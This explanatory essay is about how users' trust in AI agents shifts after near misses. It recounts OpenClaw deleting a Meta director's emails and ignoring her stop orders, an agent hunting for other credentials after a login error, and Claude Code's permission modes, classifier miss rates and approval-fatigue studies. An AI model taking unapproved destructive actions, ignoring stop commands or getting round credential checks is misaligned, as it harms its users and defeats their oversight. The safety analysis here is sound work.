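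The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that the summary left out Yue's instruction, and the agent continued the cleanup as if she had never given it.

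Yue's screenshots show the agent starting what it labeled a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes there. Readers later told her that OpenClaw would have obeyed a message consisting only of the word "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but all of her messages included other words.

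Yue herself offered the compaction explanation, which also accounts for why the same instruction had worked on the toy inbox. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. This doesn't disprove her explanation, because her question restated the rule, so the agent could claim to remember it even if the summary had dropped it.

### How much email she lost

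The agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds" of emails. Its commands show that the account was on Gmail, which only moves archived messages out of the inbox and normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored nearly everything, though it is unclear whether she needed to.

The story became exaggerated as it spread. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post had close to 10 million views and describes a debate about it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, said there that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) understates the event by saying the agent "attempted" to delete emails. That entry relies on one press report,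 which relies on Yue.

The deletion is best described as a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either by luck or because something stopped it. Yue happened to be close enough to run to her computer, and the agent happened to use commands that move mail to the trash. If she had been on a plane, the agent would have finished deleting the emails, and she might not have checked the trash within 30 days.

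### What Yue, OpenClaw and its users did next

A commenter asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, adding that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Many people who replied to Crane after the PocketOS deletion blamed him, but Yue blamed herself, particularly for trusting the agent too much, which is the explanation that should lead to more caution.

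The only change on record is smaller than that. The agent wrote a rule into a file called MEMORY.md requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before any bulk operation on email, messages or the calendar. Tom's Hardware notes that this file's contents survive compaction, so the rule addresses the failure that occurred. But like Lemkin's code freeze, it is only a written instruction. Yue had already tried to restrain the agent this way before the deletion by removing instructions that told it to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Letting the agent read mail but not move it would have protected her even if it forgot all its instructions. It is unclear whether she did this, or whether she let OpenClaw back into her real inbox at all.

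The software changed within about two days. The release notes for OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 list new phrases that stop the agent, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. The notes don't mention her, but the match is probably not a coincidence. The developers adapted, but this change only helps users stop a deletion and doesn't keep an approval rule from disappearing. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 31, added a new memory system for agents that lose track of long conversations.

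Evidence about other users is indirect. Some people who replied to Yue suggested workarounds, such as limiting what the agent could damage or having a second OpenClaw monitor the first. The community's Openclaw Newsletter of February 25 listed the deletion as a safety warning with more than 500 reactions, next to a Chinese setup guide with more than 848. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), from a Chinese business and technology site, reports that weekly OpenClaw downloads peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March, about three weeks after Yue's post.

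By September, downloads had fallen back to where they were before the craze. Huxiu attributes the drop to Anthropic, which stopped people from running OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions and so doubled their costs, and to rivals that were easier to install. The timing supports this explanation over fear of losing an inbox, which should have reduced downloads in the weeks when millions of people were reading about the deletion.

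Downloads also don't show how much freedom users gave the agent. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, using 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw between January 31 and April 26, 2026. A language model sorted the posts by what the user cared about and whether the user got it. Users' concerns centered on the conditions they set for the agent, such as what it cost, what it could access and when it had to ask. Users got what they wanted in 68% of posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 11% of posts about exposure to risk.

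OpenClaw's users thought about access and approval, but the study treats the three months as one period, so it can't show whether Yue's story changed anything. Because the posts have dates, the researchers could compare how often people described restricting their agents in the three weeks before February 22 and the three weeks after.

Futurism's *Safety Last*, published just after Yue's post, reports that executives at Meta, her employer, and at other companies had banned employees from using OpenClaw on work machines. The ban didn't cover private inboxes, and it came before the deletion, so the deletion cannot have caused it. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) says that by September Meta was encouraging its staff to use a similar agent of its own. The company seems to have objected to an outside agent on its machines, not to agents in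 general.

### Outcome bias

If Yue's real inbox had been slightly smaller and compaction had never started, the agent would have waited for her approval, and she would probably have counted the day as another success. But her decision would have been just as risky. Judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by the risk known at the time is called outcome bias.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in five studies published in 1988. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions. In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation with an 8% death rate for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The students rated the choice as better when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died, although the odds were the same in both versions. Aiyer and colleagues repeated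 this study in 2023 with 692 online participants and found the bias again.

In their other studies, Baron and Hershey used different decisions, including gambles for money, and changed the question. Participants rated the decision maker's competence or their own willingness to let that person decide for them, and good outcomes raised these ratings too. Most participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said they shouldn't, but they still let outcomes affect them.

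Before each new task, an agent's user faces a similar question about whether to let someone else decide. If users judge agents the way these students judged physicians, every lucky session will make them more willing to delegate. The same bias would lead a user who had set sensible limits but suffered a freak loss to judge the agent, and herself, too harshly. Publicized failures might therefore make people more careful for a poor reason, and the effect could fade as soon as a few sessions went well.

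### "The system held" or "it almost failed"

A near miss has a good outcome and a warning in it, so it isn't obvious which of the two people will notice. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Students, NASA staff and contractors evaluated a fictional manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft after skipping a peer review and failing to investigate a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings:

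- The mission succeeded without trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the position of the sun happened to let the craft keep transmitting data.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong place, and the craft was lost.

The manager made the same decisions every time. Participants treated the near miss as a success, judging him about as favorably after it as after the trouble-free mission, and more harshly after the loss.

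In another study, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on or wait while a dust storm threatened. They told everyone the same probability that a severe storm would wreck the rover, but participants who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms were more likely to drive. The earlier escapes made the danger feel smaller, even though participants already knew the odds.

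Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin then asked when a near miss has the opposite effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), they ran experiments on evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. The participants had varying experience with such hazards. Some read about a past event in which disaster did not happen, such as a storm that left their house untouched. Others read details showing that disaster almost happened, such as nearby damage that could easily have been to their own house.

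People who took the first reading, "the system held", underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions against it. The second reading, "it almost failed", counteracted this and made people more likely to protect themselves. Both groups had escaped harm, so the difference came from how they understood the escape.

Both readings appeared after Yue's post. A person who learns that the word "stop" would have worked, and that the mail was probably still in the trash, can conclude that OpenClaw is fine for anyone who knows how to use it. A commenter quoted by Hindustan Times instead called her loss inconvenient and told readers to imagine an agent deleting a shop's order database. Research by Tinsley and her colleagues suggests that the second kind of comment should do more to make readers careful. Exaggerated versions of the story might too, since someone who believes the whole inbox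 is gone can't conclude that the system worked. But exaggeration would be a poor way to teach caution, for the same reasons that invented stories about sofas would be.

These experiments are a limited guide to how people react to agents' errors. Participants mostly made hypothetical choices, and the researchers could tell them that an escape was luck, whereas nobody tells OpenClaw's users why an error turned out to be harmless.

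### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how the people responsible for the joint had come to accept damage to it.

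The design allowed for no damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and classified the risk as acceptable. More damage followed on later flights. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and after analyzing the damage the engineers widened the range they considered normal. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching in the cold. Managers questioned their data, which did not clearly prove the danger, and the company withdrew its objection.

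In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, documented and reviewed each decision to accept the damage, and gradually stopped seeing it as a warning. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

Outcome bias is an error in one person's judgment of one decision, while normalization of deviance changes the standard a whole group uses to judge later decisions. Suppose a company requires a person to approve any deletion of more than 10 emails. The agent deletes 20 by mistake, nobody misses them, and the company raises the limit to 20. If this happens five more times and the limit doubles each time, the agent can delete up to 640 emails without asking, though each step looked modest compared with the one before. An employee who joins then has no biased memories to correct, having seen none of the near misses, but will still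 take 640 as the rule.

The remedies also differ. A single user can ask what she would have thought of her settings if the emails had been gone for good. A company needs a record of the original limit and the reason for it, and someone who compares new proposals with that limit rather than with last month's limit. Yue had no colleagues sharing her inbox and no written standard to erode, so her case looks much more like trust growing with experience than like NASA's.

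### Four hundred sessions without a disaster

How much should a clean record reassure someone? The developer with the online shop, from the earlier example, has now run 400 agent sessions without a disaster. Assume that sessions are independent and that each has the same risk *p*. The chance of getting through all 400 is (1 − *p*)^400. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%.

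The 95% upper bound on her risk is 0.75% per session. If the true risk were higher, fewer than one in twenty developers would have a record as clean as hers. At 0.75%, she should expect three disasters in her next 400 sessions.

Her real risk may be far lower than the bound, which is not a best guess. Her clean record is weak evidence of how much lower, because she had a 67% chance of one if the risk is 0.1% per session and a 99.6% chance if it is 0.001%. With the earlier figures of $50,000 for a disaster and $1 per session for permission prompts, the prompts are well worth paying for at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

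Now suppose the agent made 20 errors in those sessions, such as deleting a test file or sending a draft too early, and all of them proved harmless. If *q* is the share of errors that would be catastrophic, the chance that 20 independent errors are all harmless is (1 − *q*)^20, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 14%. So as many as one error in seven could still be catastrophic. To bring that upper bound down to 1%, she would need 299 harmless errors in a row, which would take almost 6,000 sessions at her rate of one error every 20 sessions.

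Both calculations overstate what Yue could infer from her experience, because they assume that the risk stays constant, and hers did not. If the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the agent could not lose her instruction that way there, so even a thousand successful sessions would have given her no evidence about this failure. The calculations also assume that errors are independent, which they may not be. If her agent made the same mistake 20 times for the same reason, the 20 errors are closer to a single observation, and one harmless error is very little evidence that the risk is low.

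### When harmless errors are good evidence

Someone could fairly object that this makes users look more foolish than they are. If catastrophic errors were common, some of the 20 would have been catastrophic, so it is reasonable to treat the harmless errors as evidence, though not proof, that catastrophic ones are rare. A person who initially thought every value of *q* from 0 to 100% was equally likely should lower their average estimate from 50% to about 4.5% after 20 harmless errors.

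Baron and Hershey's experiments don't rule out this reply. Their participants understood that they had all the information the decision maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. But an agent's user can't see how likely the agent is to misread an instruction, and its results are among the few things she can learn from. Some of what looks like outcome bias in agent users is therefore ordinary learning.

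The reply holds if the errors happened under the conditions she'll face next and whatever made them harmless will still be there. Suppose an agent can move mail to the trash but can't empty it. If it wrongly trashed twenty emails and she found and restored them, that is good evidence that she could recover the twenty-first, although she could have learned as much by reading the agent's permissions. But if the emails survived because she happened to be at her desk, the errors are evidence that the agent deletes things it shouldn't.

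Learning from experience also works better for frequent, cheap errors than for rare, expensive ones. If one error in 500 costs $50,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average error costs $100, but a user who has seen 20 errors has a 96% chance of having seen only free ones. She may have learned a lot about ordinary mistakes but nothing about the expensive one. As users gain experience, they should probably relax about frequent, cheap errors but keep limits on deletions, payments and messages to strangers, regardless of the agent's record.

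### What experienced agent users report

The closest thing to a direct test is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026. The researchers had first used Reddit posts to define 23 kinds of failure in delegated work, including "under-escalation", in which an agent takes a consequential action without asking, as Yue's did. Each participant read short scenarios about five of these kinds, said whether they had experienced each one, and rated it from 1 to 5, for a total of 365 ratings.

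| Participant's experience of the failure | Ratings | Seriousness, compared with those who had experienced it | Willingness to delegate similar tasks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | – | – |
| Had not, but could imagine it | 114 | 0.60 points higher | 0.87 points lower |
| Had not, and thought it implausible | 64 | 0.84 points higher | 0.98 points lower |

People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues connect this with research on risky choice, which has found that people give more weight to a risk they read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If that explains the result, reading about a failure might deter people more than experiencing one.

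The comparison has several weaknesses, though. Participants who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent case, while the others rated an imagined one after reading a scenario drawn from Reddit complaints. The real cases may have been milder. The study also recruited people who use agents almost constantly, so anyone who gave up after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. It was not an experiment, and cause and effect could run the other way, since people who delegate freely will encounter more failures. The study also relied on what people said they did or would do, and it did not separate near misses from failures that caused harm.

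Its findings on remedies may be more useful. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing what the agent is permitted to do, while those who had experienced one leaned toward giving it better instructions or checking its work by hand. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it was asked to, discarded the changes and redid the fix. This participant then began spelling out the limits of each task and reviewing every change before accepting it, and was still somewhat likely to delegate again. These habits are a form of adaptation, and the review is a real safeguard, but better instructions are a weaker one, as both Lemkin and Yue discovered.

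People who rely on their own experience may also forget some of the failures they have seen. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them for an example of something going wrong. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of delegation, and the scenarios then reminded participants of many more. A user who remembers five harmless errors may have seen fifty, or may have forgotten one that nearly caused harm.

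A smaller study suggests that people don't judge agents by results alone. *Assistant or Actor* (2026) had 20 students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, using prepared folders and a test email account. Students could regret delegating a task when the agent acted without first showing them its plan, even if the result was good, which is the reverse of outcome bias. But the study was a single session of about 45 minutes, too short to show whether the regret lasts or whether weeks of good results wear it away, as they seem to have done for Yue.

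### An experiment with four mailboxes

None of these studies gives agent users a near miss and then observes their settings. An experiment could do so without risking anyone's real email. Researchers would build a realistic mailbox for each participant and pay a bonus that depends on finishing the work quickly with all the important messages intact. An agent would sort the mail, and chance would decide which of four things happened:

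1. The agent makes no mistake.
2. It trashes 300 messages, and the participant gets them back. The screen reports that the recovery system worked.
3. It trashes the same 300 messages, and the participant gets them back in the same way. The screen reports that the trash would have emptied itself five minutes later.
4. It trashes the 300 messages, and they are gone.

Everyone would then receive a second, larger mailbox and choose how much the agent may do in it without approval. The second and third groups matter most, because they see the same error and recovery and differ only in how the screen describes it. If the near-miss research applies to agents, the second group should give the agent more freedom than the third. It might even give more freedom than the first group, which would mean that an error that did no lasting harm made people less careful than no error at all.

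The experiment would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share who let the agent work unsupervised. Participants should also return a few weeks later and be given a third mailbox, to show whether any caution lasts. A further group could read about another participant's lost mail instead of losing their own. Comparing this group with the fourth would show whether a reported failure deters people more than one they experienced, with severity held equal this time.

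## Claude Code's permission settings: how much autonomy users grant

Anthropic already has data similar to what the mailbox experiment would collect. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, choose how much the agent may do without asking, and the company can see many of those choices. In 2026 it published some of the figures, tested whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt, and then changed the default permission setting for new sessions.

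### The main settings

Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes what Claude Code may do in each mode. Users can also write allow-rules, which approve certain commands in advance.

| Setting | Who approves a command | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, for most file edits, shell commands and network requests | The user's refusals |
| Manual mode with allow-rules | Nobody, if the command matches a rule; otherwise the user | How narrow the rules are |
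| Bypass mode | Nobody, apart from a few especially dangerous actions | Rules that forbid an action outright |
| Auto mode | A classifier, which is a second AI model | The classifier's refusals, and a return to prompts after repeated blocks |

An allow-rule can be narrow, such as permission to run one code formatter, or broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Because a Python program can delete files or contact a server, the broad rule comes close to bypass mode. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while instructions in the chat only influence what the model tries to do. Lemkin's code freeze and Yue's request to wait for her approval were both chat instructions.

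Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team customers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because developers can undo such edits. Most other actions go to a fast filter that blocks when in doubt. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the filter blocks, and it reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4%. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade them to allow an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

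In one of Anthropic's examples of a blocked action, an agent ran into a login error and began searching files for other tokens it could use. This closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic adapted the example from an internal log of its agents' misbehavior, which also includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let through 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history.

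Other products offer similar choices. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in late May and early June. OpenAI's Codex asked the user for permission by default and appeared to have an AI model review some actions. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Codex also has a full-access mode, and Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI let users choose between approving commands and letting them run without approval.

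### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on February 18, 2026, compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

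Both increases make sense if people are changing how they supervise. Users who approve each step can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to watch and step in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, since effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they doubt that approving every action adds much safety.

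The interruption figures only modestly support this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets them less generously, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who interrupts because the agent is slow was paying attention, but that doesn't show they would have spotted a dangerous command in time, which at PocketOS meant within nine seconds.

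The rise in auto-approval may also be partly because users who auto-approve are more likely to keep using Claude Code. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and the other 800 never do. If all 200 reach 750 sessions but only 250 of the others do, auto-approvers make up 44% of the experienced group, even though nobody has changed a setting. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that people slowly come to trust the agent. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. Tracking the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate these explanations.

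Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzes Claude Code data from customers of Jellyfish, a software analytics company. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had low supervision, meaning a person was actively involved at most 30% of the time. But Jellyfish ends a turn when the user next types something, so the longest turns are almost certain to look unsupervised, even if somebody was watching the screen. Some of these agents also did little work during their turns. One ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

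Light supervision is also less worrying if the agent can't do much harm. In its study, Anthropic examined 998,481 agent actions taken through its public API, which other companies use to build their own products. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and that only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always see what its customers' systems did with the results.

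### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

By August, Anthropic had reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading them.

The contrast shows that users push back when the agent asks about something they care about. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so a developer can easily see whether the approach is wrong, while a permission prompt may show one line of code out of hundreds. But a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Rejecting a plan is also weak evidence of concern about safety, because it is often just a request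 for a better plan.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had ever used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that "5%" allow every shell command and "another 43%" have rules that are nearly as broad. If those are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who had a rule had a very broad one. If they are percentages of the people with rules, about 24% of active users had a very broad rule. Either way, many people in manual mode were seeing far fewer prompts than the name suggests.

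A broad rule may not be reckless if the developer runs the agent in a sandbox or on a computer with nothing valuable on it. Anthropic's figures don't show how many developers did this, or whether the sessions that began in bypass mode could reach production systems.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic showed them one they ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

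Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The first and last figures in the table are calculated from the totals Anthropic published. They suggest that a human second check would have added very little in this study. Of the 116 commands auto mode missed, the testers caught six, or 5%, which is even lower than their overall rate.

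The result is impressive, but it probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, were paid to complete a study, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer has much more reason to stop at an unfamiliar command that would delete her own customers' orders. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they refused less often as the prompts accumulated, as expected from approval fatigue.

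Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to make auto mode the default and promotes it as a way to run agents for longer. It chose the commands, and a classifier may do especially well on commands that are "clearly dangerous". The classifier's 17% miss rate on the 52 real cases suggests that it does somewhat worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still large enough that auto mode would probably outperform most people who click through prompts all day, though it might do worse than someone who reads every prompt.

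### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and its safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

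These are percentages of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample of all sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe among flagged sessions but be slightly less safe overall. If both modes had the same number of flags, auto mode would be much safer overall. Anthropic did not publish the number of flags per session in each mode, so its figures don't show which mode is safer overall.

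The people in the two groups probably differed as well. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, sessions that could damage a production database were more often run in manual mode. Randomly assigning users to a mode would have avoided this problem.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test agents against attacks hidden in text they read. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models seem to account for most of the resistance, not the classifier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than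 constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and asked for more independent confirmation. He would still rather run agents where they cannot reach anything harmful.

### What developers told independent researchers

Researchers outside Anthropic have also found approval fatigue, though less of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

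These figures are hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 13.6%, unless many people overestimate how carefully they read. They may also read selectively. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Anthropic's testers worked in an isolated test environment, which is another reason to expect them to have been less careful than usual.

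*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with a much higher refusal rate. Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third were for actions they were meant to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command among many ordinary ones. However, the bad actions in Yan's experiment were often mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so participants may sometimes have approved them because they liked the idea.

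In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven excessive actions, but participants approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance, and mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, and approved two thirds of those the agent asked about. Claude Code's classifier can refuse an action and let the agent look for a safer route, so a tired user has fewer chances to approve an excessive one.

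*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether news of failures makes people careful. The researchers surveyed 203 developers in August and September. They asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secrets, and whether they knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, involving agents.

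| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Aware of an incident or worrying practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Not aware of any | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The first group was much less careful, the opposite of what we would expect if hearing about failures deterred people. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

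This result doesn't show that bad news makes people careless, because the survey took place at one point in time and the careless habits could have come first. Developers who follow agents closely may also hear about more incidents and feel more confident, in a way that hours of use don't measure. Perhaps 80% of the aware group would have approved without close review if they had heard nothing, in which case the news made them more careful. The awareness question also covered much more than headline disasters, including problems such as secrets left in generated code. Finally, Wu and colleagues surveyed only people who still used agents, which left out anyone who had given them up in alarm.

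Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of adaptation, meaning that people who gave agents more autonomy made up for it in other ways, and found none. These developers approved more actions without close review, and none of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards was statistically significant. Yet in 59% of the answers about what would make them grant more autonomy, developers asked for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo. Many developers seem to want safeguards but to be waiting for someone else to provide them.

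### Usage figures beside the dates of the incidents

None of the published usage figures shows a fall in autonomy that follows a well-known failure.

| Measurement | Period | Publicized failure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest Claude Code turns, from Anthropic | October 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Replit, in July 2025 | Up until early January, then down somewhat |
| Longest turns, from Jellyfish | March and April 2026 | PocketOS, in late April | Stable for one model; a newer one peaked and settled near 90 minutes |
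| Users with an allow-rule for shell commands | The weeks up to June 2026 | PocketOS, in late April | Up about one percentage point a week |
| Share of prompts approved | About March, then August 2026 | PocketOS, in between | 93%, then 97% |

The one visible dip, in the length of Claude Code's longest turns, began in mid-January. That was about half a year after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, more than a month before Yue's emails were moved to the trash, and before the Financial Times reported on Kiro's outage. Anthropic suggests explanations unrelated to these incidents. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped ambitious hobby projects for narrower tasks at work.

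Refusals fell from 7% of permission prompts to 3% over a period that included PocketOS, if Anthropic calculated both figures in the same way. Deterrence would predict a rise. Users may have paid less attention, or newer models may have made fewer requests worth refusing. Some users who disliked prompts had also moved to auto mode by then, which would tend to raise the share of refusals.

These figures could still have missed a dip. The series began too late to capture the reaction to Replit, and Anthropic's February study came out before the reports about Kiro and Yue. The later figures are mostly snapshots, so they would not show someone who turned the prompts back on for two weeks after reading about PocketOS and then turned them off again.

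Some of the measures can hardly fall. The 62% who have ever used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking include anyone who did so once, even if a disaster later scared them into never doing it again. An allow-rule stays in the settings until somebody removes it. A developer who reacted to Crane's post by taking a production token away from her agent would have made the agent much safer without changing any of these numbers.

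General growth in use is even less informative. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice the share of GitHub projects they did in late 2025, so the incidents did not drive developers away in large numbers, but this growth doesn't measure how much autonomy users grant. To check for a real dip in autonomy, Anthropic could publish the daily share of sessions in each permission mode for accounts that existed before April 25, from a month before Crane's post to a month after.

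### Auto mode as the default

Claude Code's default settings were cautious for most of the period in which agents were making headlines. When auto mode launched in March, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that Claude Code asked for approval of each file write and shell command unless the user chose otherwise. Team administrators had to enable auto mode before anyone could use it.

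On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had saved a different default might see one prompt asking whether to switch, and settings fixed by an administrator didn't change. Enterprise customers and companies using the API got more time, but current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) described auto mode in November as the default on all plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which brings it to people who don't write software.

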